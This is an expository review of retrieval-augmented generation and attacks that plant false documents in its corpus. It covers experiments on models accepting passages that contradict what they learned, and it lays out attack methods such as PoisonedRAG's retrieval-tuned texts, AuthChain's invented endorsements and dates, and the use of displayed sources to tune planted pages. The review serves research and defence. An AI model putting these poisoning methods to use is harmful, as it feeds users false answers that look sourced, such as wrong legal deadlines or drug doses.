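# Attacks on the gap between what a model learned and what it retrieves in retrieval-augmented generation

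## How a retrieval-augmented system combines memory and documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that the system fetches at that moment. Search engines that write out an answer work this way, as do many customer-support assistants and legal research tools. The model contributes what it learned in training, which researchers call parametric knowledge because it is stored in the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The documents contribute facts too recent or too private to be in the training data.

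A retrieved document sometimes contradicts what the model learned. Operators generally want the system to follow the document, since correcting the model is much of the reason for retrieving documents. That preference is also a weakness, because somebody who can place a document where the system will find it may change the answer without altering the model. The person who asked still sees a fluent reply, often with a source attached.

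### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a language model of 400 million parameters to a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. Models are much larger now, but the basic sequence of steps has not changed.

Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits the corpus, the documents the system searches, into short passages. Lewis and colleagues, for example, split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The system stores these vectors in an index. According to *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026), the operator can update the system's knowledge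 by refreshing this index, with less need to retrain the model.

When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The retriever looks for the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's, usually by a dot product or a cosine, and returns the best k of them; five is a common choice. These passages, the retrieved context, go to the generator together with the question and the operator's standing instructions, and the generator writes the answer. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, put the process into one line:

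$$a = G(q, R_k(q, K))$$

In the formula, q is the question, K is the corpus, R is the retriever, R_k(q, K) is the set of k passages it selects for q, G is the generator, and a is the answer. Parametric knowledge has no symbol of its own because it is part of G. The formula also has no term for whether a passage is true. The retriever measures closeness to the question, and a false passage can be just as close as a true one. A passage may include a date or an author's name, but the generator receives these as more text, and whoever wrote the passage could have made them up.

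In the original version the retriever's scores still counted when the system composed its answer. One of the two variants that Lewis and colleagues built computed the probability of an answer separately for each passage z and then took a weighted sum:

$$p(a \mid q) \approx \sum_{z \in R_k(q,K)} p(z \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, z)$$

The weight p(z | q) is the probability that the retriever assigns to the passage. Systems in later attack studies generally place all k passages in a single context instead. If the passages conflict with each other or with what the model learned in training, the generator has to resolve the conflict as it writes.

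A retrieval-augmented system still uses its memory when it has documents. On Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, the 2020 system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A program that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero on those questions.

### Why operators want the document to win

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives April 2023 as the cutoff of GPT-4. A model with that cutoff cannot have learned from its training data who won an election in 2024. Replacing a page in an index is much faster and cheaper than retraining a large model.

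Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing the indexed pages is enough to update a system's answers. They listed 82 world leaders whose offices had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked a model who held each office, once with an index of Wikipedia from 2016 and once with an index from 2018. With the matching index, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong index, it correctly named 12% and 4%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the difference came from the index.

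This is very useful for operators, but nothing in the experiment depends on the new index being accurate. Lewis and colleagues consider it an advantage that people can edit the index directly, but this also helps anyone who edits it dishonestly.

### Three situations that look alike to the model

Suppose a client wants to appeal to a tribunal, and her lawyer asks a RAG system how long she has. The model learned in training that the period is 30 days, but the retriever returns a notice, apparently from the tribunal, that gives 45 days. This is a context-memory conflict, in which a retrieved passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge.

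Suppose the notice is fake and the period is still 30 days, so the model's memory is correct. If the system answers 45 days and the client files on day 40, she will miss the deadline.

Now suppose the notice is real. The tribunal extended the period after the model's training cutoff, so the model's memory is outdated and the document is true. A system that sticks to 30 days will tell a client who calls on day 35 that she is too late, when she has ten days left.

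Alternatively, the model may never have learned anything about this tribunal. Then there is no conflict between its memory and the notice, and it will most likely answer 45 days whether the notice is real or not. Operators build many RAG systems for questions like this, about internal records or last week's events. A defence that checks documents against the model's memory has nothing to compare them with in these cases.

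The generator responds to the fake notice as it would to the real one, because the question, the passage and its weights are the same in both cases. It gives the same answer, or the same mixture of answers if the operator lets it sample at random. Forty-five days is correct only if the tribunal changed the rule. *ConflictBank* (2024), a benchmark for such conflicts, lists misinformation and change over time as separate causes. The benchmark's builders know which cause they put in, but the model has only the text. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the text is not enough. It reports that, in the configuration tested, a model adopted an update that named the question at hand nearly as readily when the update's value was false as when it was true.

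This argument holds only if nothing else in the context differs, but something often does. Other passages may contradict the notice, or its figure may be absurd. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models rely more on their own memory when a passage is less plausible. That helps against implausible fakes, but an attacker can pick a plausible number, and 45 days is about as plausible as 30. The paper also found that the same passage can help in a task that requires documents and do harm in one that requires memory, so a fixed preference for either source will fail on some tasks.

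Outdated memory causes a further problem in an agent, a system in which the model acts through tools and may decide for itself whether to search. *BlindToChange* (2026) points out that an agent that isn't given the update must first infer that its memory may be out of date before it will search. A remembered 30-day rule, for example, includes no sign that it has lapsed.

Favoring retrieved documents over the model's memory can still be a sensible policy on average. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a prevalent cause of conflict between context and memory, and an operator whose conflicts mostly come from genuine updates will gain more than she loses by deferring to the documents. But this average covers conflicts that arise on their own, whereas an attacker deliberately creates a conflict on a question he chooses.

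### Who can write to the corpus

The attacker needs a way to get text into K. If the system searches the web, anyone who can publish a page can try this, and they can use search-engine optimisation to make the page rank higher and so more likely to be retrieved. For Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. Employees can add text to a company's internal corpus, and so can outsiders whose files the company imports. For example, a firm that indexes its litigation files also indexes the opposing party's letters and exhibits.

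Official rules give attackers a less obvious route into the document collection. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) studies a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. Such a collection draws on many sources and changes by amendment, so a document of doubtful origin that claims to amend a rule could realistically be added. A new amendment is not suspicious in itself, because genuine ones are added too.

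An attacker often has only write access to the corpus. In the setting that Zhurekbay and colleagues study, he knows the question he is targeting, its correct answer and the wrong answer he wants the system to give. He cannot see the generator's weights, the operator's instructions, the rest of the corpus or how the retriever ranks passages, and he does not know which defence, if any, is running. He may insert one document of at most 100 words.

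Researchers call such an attacker "black-box", but they define the term differently. Zou and colleagues also forbid their black-box attacker to query the retriever or the generator, though by default they let the attacker plant five documents for each question. In the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), a black-box attacker may send queries and study what comes back, which makes the attacker considerably stronger. A white-box attacker knows the internals of a component. This is realistic for the retriever because operators often use one that anybody can download.

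### Being found and being believed

An attacker can try to change a system's answer by placing a poisoned document in its corpus. Based on the system's structure, Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that the document must meet. The retrieval condition is that the document must be among the k passages the retriever selects, because otherwise it never reaches the generator. The generation condition is that the generator must give the attacker's answer when the document is its only context.

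Meeting the generation condition as stated does not guarantee that an attack succeeds. A document that produces the attacker's answer when it is the only passage given to the model may fail alongside four legitimate passages. Zou and colleagues claim only that meeting the condition makes the attacker's answer more likely in such a mixed set.

The two conditions can conflict. The text closest to a question is the question itself, which contains no claim. Zou and colleagues planted copies of the questions as a baseline on Natural Questions, and the retriever fetched all of them, but the system gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. They also planted passages that supported the false answer but were not tuned for retrieval. About half of these reached the generator, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the retriever found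 nearly all of the untuned passages and the attack succeeded every time. An attacker therefore does not always need to tune a passage for retrieval, because a false passage on the right topic is sometimes retrieved anyway.

### False claims and prompt injection

A poisoned document in this sense makes a false claim about the world. Prompt injection is text in a document that gives the model instructions. In the tribunal example, the fake notice says the appeal period is 45 days, whereas an injection would tell the model to answer "45 days" regardless of its other information. Tran and colleagues also distinguish misleading evidence from injected instructions, although the same planted file can contain both.

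The distinction between injected instructions and false claims matters most for defence. Documents about appeal periods should not contain text addressed to the model, so a filter can look for such text, and Zou and colleagues cite earlier work that detected injected instructions with few false alarms. A false deadline is harder to filter because it has the same form as a true one, and an operator cannot remove all claims about deadlines when the system is meant to find them.

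*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* argues that if a model adopts whatever an update tells it, a channel for updates works much like a channel for instructions, because whoever controls the update's wording also controls the model's answer. The practical difference between updates and instructions is even smaller for an agent, because an agent that believes the wrong deadline may file on the wrong day.

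### Counting successes

Studies report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Zhurekbay and colleagues write it as ASR = S_u / N, where S_u is the number of successes and N is the number of questions (100 per dataset in their study). The rate is easy to compute, but it is difficult to decide what counts as a success.

Most studies count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears as a string in the reply. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues measured a success rate of 97% with string matching and 92% with human readers. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a much wider gap. They planted one passage per question on HotpotQA and used no defence. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies, but a second model classified only 35 as endorsing it and another 9 as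 uncertain. String matching counts a reply as a success even if it mentions the false answer only to reject it. One likely reason the gaps differ is that Zou and colleagues planted five passages and retrieved five, which left the model little honest text to use against the claim.

The two studies also choose questions differently, so their rates are not strictly comparable. Zhurekbay and colleagues keep only questions that the system answers correctly before the attack. Zou and colleagues do not filter this way, and their system got about 30% of the Natural Questions items wrong before any attack.

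Refusals, by contrast, make the attack success rate misleadingly low, since a system that declines every question has a rate of zero. The thesis by He uses a stricter test, in which a reply counts as a successful attack only if it contains the attacker's value, omits every correct one and is not a refusal. Even so, several defended versions of the building-regulations system reached low rates largely by declining between 69% and 80% of the poisoned questions.

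## 2021–2026: what models do when a document contradicts their memory

An attack success rate measures the whole system, including the search. To test the generator alone, researchers skip the search and put a contradictory passage straight into the context. The first such experiments mostly addressed operators' worry that models would ignore their documents. But the researchers usually created the conflict with a false document, so their results also show how readily a model accepts one.

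### Swapped names and a hundred passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer was a name, date, number or place, each paired with a passage containing the answer. They then used a program to replace every mention of the answer in the passage with something else, usually of the same type. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, for example, the program replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

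The model was T5, which Longpre and colleagues trained further on questions with retrieved passages. They kept only the questions that it answered correctly from the original passage. After the edit they counted how often it gave the original answer (p_o) and how often the substitute (p_s), and computed a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

A ratio of 0 means the model never went back to the original answer, and a ratio of 1 means it never adopted the substitute. The ratio excludes the many replies that matched neither answer.

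A model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer from the edited passage in more than half of cases. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so in up to 75%. Some of the other replies were made up. For example, when the edited passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

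Much of this memory came from the extra training. The ratio was 27.1% on Natural Questions test items whose answers had also appeared in the training questions, but 1.5% on items with new answers. On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

Longpre and colleagues treated the behaviour as a fault and reduced it by adding edited passages to the training data. The ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on unfamiliar, unedited questions improved by 4 to 7 points. This is a clear gain for an operator whose documents are accurate, but the model also learned to give the passage's answer when the passage was false, which is what an attacker would want. Before this training, when the program replaced a number with a piece of text, the model still gave the original answer at least 83%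 of the time on familiar questions. Longpre and colleagues noted that this might make models with the older behaviour partly robust to poisoning with obviously false answers.

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) objected in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* that real systems read more than one passage. They used a model that reads up to 100 passages together and swapped the answer in all of them. The memorisation ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

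The same experiments suggest that the model relied so little on its memory mainly because it was trained with many passages, rather than because it saw many at test time. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on 100 passages per question and then showed it a single edited one, the memorization ratio on Natural Questions was 1.5%, compared with 14.1% for a model trained on one passage per question. A single retrieved passage contained the right answer only about half the time, so the model trained on one passage had to learn to answer from memory, whereas a set of 100 contained the answer nearly 90% of the time. On TriviaQA, the number of passages shown at test time also made some difference (13.3% with one and 8.5% with 100), but less than the training did.

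Chen and colleagues also edited only some of the passages, so that the documents contradicted each other. The model then favoured the answer that matched its memory, and its confidence hardly changed. This counts against a 2021 proposal by Longpre and colleagues that a system could decline to answer when its confidence dropped. They had found lower confidence on the edited passage in 64% to 74% of cases.

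### Fluent counter-evidence

Replacing a name in a passage often leaves inconsistencies. If a program changes "Washington D.C." to "London", the passage calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that the earlier results depended on such inconsistencies, so they had ChatGPT write the contradictory passages from scratch.

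Xie and colleagues first asked each of eight models a question without any document and had it supply background for its answer. Then they chose a different answer and told ChatGPT to write a passage supporting it. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. They dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, because a memory that weak would make a poor test. In the final test, the model chose between the remembered answer, the new answer and "uncertain".

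The models mostly kept their remembered answers when shown documents with swapped names, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2. The same models mostly switched when shown fluent passages. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, showing the models only two fluent passages reduced the memorisation ratio to 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM2. Because the models and questions were largely the same, this comparison is the best early evidence that a document's wording matters as well as its claim.

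Many of these switches were corrections, so the figures are not attack success rates. When the model's remembered answer was wrong, the contradictory passage gave the true one, and before filtering, ChatGPT's remembered answers on PopQA were wrong about as often as right (44.4% against 44.6%).

When the context held one passage supporting the model's memory and one contradicting it, the ratio rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4, and GPT-4 reached 80% on the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, though memory is a reasonable way to choose between two conflicting passages when the memory is right. Even one honest document in the context is therefore a serious obstacle for an attacker.

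### Distance, confidence and real documents

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, varied how wrong the document was. They collected nearly 1,300 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a genuine source text, and altered the answer in that text. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, significantly or comically.

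One of the paper's examples concerns the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It switched to the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but stayed with 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

Across all questions where only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o gave the document's wrong answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Where only the document was right, they gave its answer 90.3% and 90.1% of the time, respectively. Claude Opus thus resisted false documents much better without rejecting more of the true ones. This suggests, but does not prove, that it can tell true documents from false ones. The false documents included absurd values and the true ones did not, so a model that rejected only absurd values would also do well.

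Models adopted the document's value steadily less often as it moved away from their own answer. They also adopted it less often when they were more confident, in all six subject areas. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer when it had no document. An attacker does best, then, with a modest change to a fact that the model learned poorly. Such a change can still do harm, since the 45 mg that GPT-4o accepted is one and a half times the maximum dose.

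In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested the case operators have in mind, where the model's memory is wrong and a real document is right. They ran models on six question sets without documents, kept the questions where the model's answer was wrong and the document contradicted it, and then supplied the document. The models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. They were more likely to keep it when it also appeared in the document, for example as a second disease in a passage about an illness.

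But the models did not always take the right answer from the document. Kortukov and colleagues found that Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, switched to the right answer in 77.0% of conflicts and to a different wrong answer in 21.3%. Counting only replies that kept the memorized answer would have missed most of the errors.

### Why the results seemed to disagree

The table compares a main result from each study, as a percentage of replies. The two oldest studies do not report the last column for these rows, so those values are 100 minus the sum of the other percentages.

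| Study | Model and document | Remembered answer | Document's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | T5, one passage with a swapped answer | 17 | 47 | 36 |
| Chen and colleagues | Fusion-in-Decoder, 100 passages with swapped answers | 2.4 | 64.5 | 33.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | ChatGPT, two fluent passages | 3.7 | 96.1 | 0.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o, one text with a wrong value | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 |
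| Kortukov and colleagues | Llama2-7B, one genuine and correct text | 1.6 | 77.0 | 21.3 |

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes a puzzle: models ignored the document about 47% of the time in the 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, but followed it about 96% of the time in the study by Xie and colleagues. The original papers do not support the 47% figure. Longpre and colleagues report up to 20% on Natural Questions and up to 75% on NewsQA. Chen and colleagues do give 47% when they restate the 2021 result, but as the share of replies that gave the document's answer, and they put the share that kept the memory at 17%. The first share was probably mistaken for the second at some point. The 96% is accurate for ChatGPT with two passages on PopQA, and the figure for GPT-4 is 91%.

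The 49-point gap between the two figures is therefore not a real measurement. The memorisation ratios still differ, at 27% in the 2021 result and 4% for ChatGPT. The test format explains part of the contrast in the table. Xie and colleagues offered three options, whereas T5 could write anything, and more than a third of its replies matched neither answer. T5 had also learned from unreliable passages. Xie and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of passage shows that the incoherence of swapped text matters too, and that finding does not depend on the 47% figure.

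Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers had studied three different situations and compared their results as if there were only one. If the model is given only one document, the outcome depends mostly on how coherent the document is. If the model has already stated its own answer, or another passage supports that answer, the outcome depends on how well the model learned the fact. If the instructions name the source to use, they outweigh everything else.

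The paper tests this on five recent models with 450 PopQA questions, giving each model one confident sentence that contains a false answer. When the sentence came alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and DeepSeek V3's fell to 53.4%. The subject's popularity now made a difference, with Claude giving the false answer for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the most popular.

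These results are useful, but they support the theory less well than the paper suggests. In the two-turn condition, the message with the false sentence also said that a new source disagreed. Some of the drop may come from that warning rather than from the model's earlier answer. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the experiment did not vary the document's coherence, so the claim about single documents rests on the older studies.

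Those studies also contain evidence against the theory. Wu and colleagues showed their models a single text without any earlier answer, and the models' confidence still predicted whether they followed it. Llama 4 Maverick behaved similarly in Jeripity Venkata's own data. When shown only the false sentence, it adopted the false answer for 94.7% of obscure subjects and 72.0% of popular ones. The theory attributes Chen and colleagues' low ratio to the volume of evidence, but the ratio stayed low when their model read one passage. The theory is also meant to resolve a contradiction between Xie and colleagues and a paper cited as Augenstein's, but that reference leads to Xie and colleagues' own paper, which had already reported both results.

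The division into three is most useful as a reminder to check the set-up before comparing two rates. The part about instructions has the strongest support. Jeripity Venkata gave the models 100 of the questions with the same false sentence and changed only the instruction. When the instruction was to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. When the instruction was to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%.

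The near-perfect compliance in the single-sentence test may also reflect models treating the task as a reading exercise, since the question directly followed a false sentence and nothing in the prompt indicated otherwise. GPT-5.5 and Claude could still give the learned answer when instructed to.

### The same passage in different tasks

*Task Matters* tested the effect of the task itself. It first asked each model questions in several ways to identify the answers the model held consistently. It then gave the model passages that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly, and used the same passages in tasks that called for different sources of knowledge.

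When GPT-5.2 had to answer four-option questions from memory and ignore the passage, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory. A plausible contradictory passage lowered the score to 33.7%, and an implausible one lowered it to 71.8%.

The plausible passages in the paper are real texts from datasets in which a question has two or more acceptable answers, so it would be wrong to call them false. A reply counted as correct if it matched the model's earlier answer, whether or not that answer was the better one. The reported fall from 89.2% to 33.7% therefore measures how far a credible passage can pull a model away from its memory despite an instruction to use it. A false passage of equal quality might well have the same effect, but the experiment did not test that.

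GPT-5.2 also had trouble relying on the passage when it was supposed to. When told to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage was implausible and contradicted its memory than if the passage agreed with its memory. Conflict made little difference only when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage.

GPT-5.5's 6.1% under similar instructions looks much better than GPT-5.2's result, but both the models and the tests differ. Jeripity Venkata used one bare sentence and warned that it might be wrong, whereas *Task Matters* used longer passages from real sources. Changing the strength of the instructions also changed the scores in *Task Matters*, though not the order of the passage types. The 6% may therefore not carry over to realistic documents when an operator adds a line about relying on the model's own knowledge.

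Conflict also affects models that grade other models' answers, which matters for any attack study that uses such a grader. In one case described in *Task Matters*, GPT-4o was supposed to check whether a reply agreed with a reference answer. The reply did agree, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the home remedies in it were dangerous. Over 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with a human grader was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between two humans.

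### Context heads and memory heads

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing attention heads that carry information from earlier words to the position where the next word will appear. If the context gives London as the capital of Poland, some heads can carry "London" forward from the context while others raise the probability of "Warsaw". Each head adds to a running total, and the model's output depends on that total.

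According to *Task Matters*, Jin and colleagues identified attention heads in 2024 that specialise in context and others in memory, and proposed resolving conflicts by disabling or adjusting the heads responsible. Jeripity Venkata adds that these labels describe only a head's main function.

Later work makes it doubtful that heads have fixed roles that could let an operator turn a model's reliance on documents up or down. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which heads switched between the two roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Adjusting several heads at once also did not produce the sum of their separate effects. A head that appears to carry false claims in one test may support the learned answer in another, so a fix that works on one kind of passage may fail on the next.

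Fouilhé and colleagues looked at where in the network the two answers separate, though they did not re-examine individual heads. They converted each layer's intermediate result into word probabilities and compared the false capital with the true one, using 500 prompts per condition. In every model family, the gap became decisive only in the second half of the layers.

Their main experiment replicated earlier work, testing 31 models on 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets of prompts on five other subjects. Larger models generally kept the learned answer more often. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant or a reasoning model had no consistent effect. It made the learned answer 12.7 points less common in Qwen3 models and 20.9 points more common in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3.

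The wording of the question mattered even more. Rephrasing it while leaving the false statement unchanged shifted the rate of learned answers by up to 95 points in Qwen3-14B, although the abstract gives a maximum of 80. A percentage for how often a model follows documents therefore means little without the exact prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that, on certain subjects, some small models never gave the answer expected from memory because they had not learned it. An experimenter could easily mistake this for compliance with the false statement.

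### What makes a document persuasive

Coherence has the broadest support. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) that elaborated on it, and the probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Because the passage was also longer, they tested length separately by inserting neutral text about plant cells between the claim and the question. In one Pythia model, 128 tokens of this text raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%, but in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models it lowered the rate by 28 to 39 points. Elaborating on the false claim therefore persuaded models more reliably than adding neutral text did.

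Detail matters far more for a claim that contradicts a model's memory than for one that agrees with it. When Xie and colleagues showed ChatGPT a full passage for each side, it chose the contradictory answer 56.7% of the time. This fell to 18.8% when they cut the contradictory passage down to a bare statement of its answer. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way did not make ChatGPT choose the remembered answer less often. A complete passage also worked better than separate fragments. On questions that need several facts, ChatGPT switched to the other answer in 38.2% of cases after the researchers split up the evidence it had been using.

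*Task Matters* compared passages that explained why the model's earlier answer was wrong with passages that repeated the same text to a similar length. Repetition worked about as well as explanation or better in tasks that required the document, but explanations misled the models more in tasks that required memory.

A confident tone is less certain to make a model follow a document. Jeripity Venkata cites one study in which assertive wording increased compliance under controlled conditions and another that found almost no such relationship in real documents.

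A passage's position affects some models much more than others. With one passage for each answer, Llama2-7B gave the remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8% when it came last, whereas GPT-4's rate barely changed. An attacker who cannot see how the system orders its passages cannot plan for this. The number of passages is easier to influence if the attacker can add more than one document to the corpus. When Xie and colleagues added a second contradictory passage to their one-against-one test, GPT-4's memorisation ratio fell from 65.4% to 50.3%.

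## 2024–2026: planted documents that assert a false answer

Experiments on context-memory conflict give passages directly to the model, but an attacker's text must first be retrieved. Zou and colleagues describe PoisonedRAG (2024) as the first attack on the corpus to address both the retrieval condition, that the search returns the planted text, and the generation condition, that the text leads the model to give the attacker's answer. Researchers usually compare later attacks with PoisonedRAG.

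### How PoisonedRAG builds a text

The attacker picks M questions and a false answer for each. He can add N texts per question to the corpus, five by default. With K for the corpus, R_k for the retriever's top k passages and G for the generator, as before, he wants the set of texts Γ that solves this problem:

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[\,G\big(q_i,\,R_k(q_i,\,K\cup\Gamma)\big)=t_i\,\right]$$

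Here t_i is the false answer to question q_i, and the term in square brackets is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity to maximise is the attack success rate. The attacker can't solve the problem directly, because he sees neither K nor G. Even with full access, he would have to search through possible texts and run a large model on each.

Zou and colleagues divide each poisoned text P into two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means concatenation. S causes the retriever to select the text, and I causes the model to accept the false answer in it.

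The attacker first has his own language model write I, a text of about 30 words that supports the false answer. He then checks whether a model that reads only this text gives that answer. If it doesn't, he tries again, up to 50 times. In the experiments, GPT-4 needed one to three queries per text on average.

In the black-box version, S is simply the target question, word for word, which attracts the retriever without contradicting I. In the white-box version the attacker knows the retriever's two encoders, f_Q for questions and f_T for passages, and looks for the S that brings the whole text closest to the question:

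$$S=\arg\max_{S'}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(q),\,f_T(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

The attacker starts from the question and replaces words where the encoder's gradients indicate that similarity will rise. This takes about 26 seconds per text.

Zou and colleagues tested both versions with eight language models on 100 questions from each of three sets: Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million Wikipedia texts) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million web texts). With five planted texts per question, the black-box version succeeded on 88% to 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 93% to 99% from HotpotQA and 89% to 96% from MS-MARCO.

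The white-box version of the attack, which uses knowledge of the retriever, did somewhat better than the black-box version on most models but worse on others. With LLaMA-2-13B on MS-MARCO, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 91% for the black-box version. Zou and colleagues suspect that the white-box version's word replacements slightly damage the text's meaning, and that a plainly worded question at the start also helps persuade the model.

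### Why five texts help

The generator received only the five passages that the retriever returned, so five texts planted among millions were enough to fill most of its input. The attacker's texts took practically all of these places on HotpotQA, 96% on Natural Questions and 89% on MS-MARCO. The true passages were still in the corpus, but most had dropped to sixth place or lower.

The size of the corpus therefore matters very little. A poisoned text only has to rank above the few passages closest to the question, and most of the extra passages in a larger corpus are about something else. When Zou and colleagues repeated the black-box attack on 21 million passages from the December 2018 Wikipedia, it succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions.

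The attack weakened when the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted, because the extra ones were genuine. Zou and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned passages among the five retrieved, and the success rate became very high once there were more than three. The result of about 90% therefore applies when nearly all the passages given to the generator are false. Xie and colleagues had shown that a model is much harder to persuade when even one passage supports the opposing answer.

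More elaborate systems did somewhat better. Self-RAG, in which the model learns to judge the passages it retrieves and its own drafts, gave the false answer on 73% to 87% of questions. An agent that wrote its own search queries gave it on 52% to 72%. One likely reason is that the agent's queries no longer matched the question that the attacker had copied into the planted texts.

### One document with invented authorities

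A single planted document is easier to hide than five, but if the system retrieves five passages, the other four can be genuine. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents AuthChain, an attack designed for a single planted document retrieved alongside genuine ones.

AuthChain first uses a language model to identify what the question asks for, which people or things it mentions and how they are connected. The model then writes a passage that covers all of these and supports the false answer. A second model checks the passage for gaps and requests revisions, averaging 1.3 rounds. Finally, the attack invents an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date, and the date makes the attack similar to a false update.

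A poisoned passage's complete coverage matters most for questions that need several facts. A genuine passage often contains only one of them, so the generator has to combine several passages to reach the right answer, while the poisoned passage contains a complete argument for the false one. This fits Xie and colleagues' earlier finding that a complete passage influences a model's answer more than separate fragments do.

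With one planted document per question and five retrieved passages, AuthChain succeeded on 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS-MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions items, averaged over six models. These rates were 21.7 to 36.7 percentage points higher than those of PoisonedRAG when it was also limited to one planted text. Much of PoisonedRAG's original success therefore came from planting five texts per question instead of one.

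*One Shot Dominance* says that the invented authorities overcome the model's memory. The passage without them outperformed the older attacks by 10.2 to 18.8 points, and adding them widened the lead. But the main tests were not limited to questions that the models could answer from memory, so the gain shows that the endorsement and date make a passage more effective, but not that they do so by overriding what the model learned.

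### Sources that the system displays

Commercial systems often list the pages behind an answer so that users can check them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The RAG Paradox*, point out that an attacker can use the same list to learn which sites the system searches and what kind of text it retrieves. Some of those sites accept contributions from anyone.

In one test, ChatGPT and Perplexity both used a profile of an invented man in their answers after it was published on LinkedIn and Wikipedia. This is direct evidence that an outsider can put text into a commercial system's context, but it was the easiest possible case, because the models had learned nothing about the man and no genuine page could contradict the profile.

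The full attack uses a language model to break the question into parts and infer from the displayed passages which expressions got each one retrieved. The model then writes a document that uses similar expressions, states the false answer and describes the correct one as outdated. On HotpotQA, with the Contriever retriever, this reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 46.6% to 4.2%. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 49.5% to 16.6%.

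Choi and colleagues also report success rates of 95.8% and 81.8% for these two tests, but those figures are hard to compare with PoisonedRAG's because they include any reply that lacks the correct answer, as long as the system retrieved a poisoned document. GPT-4o missed about half of the questions before the attack, so many of these replies would have been wrong anyway.

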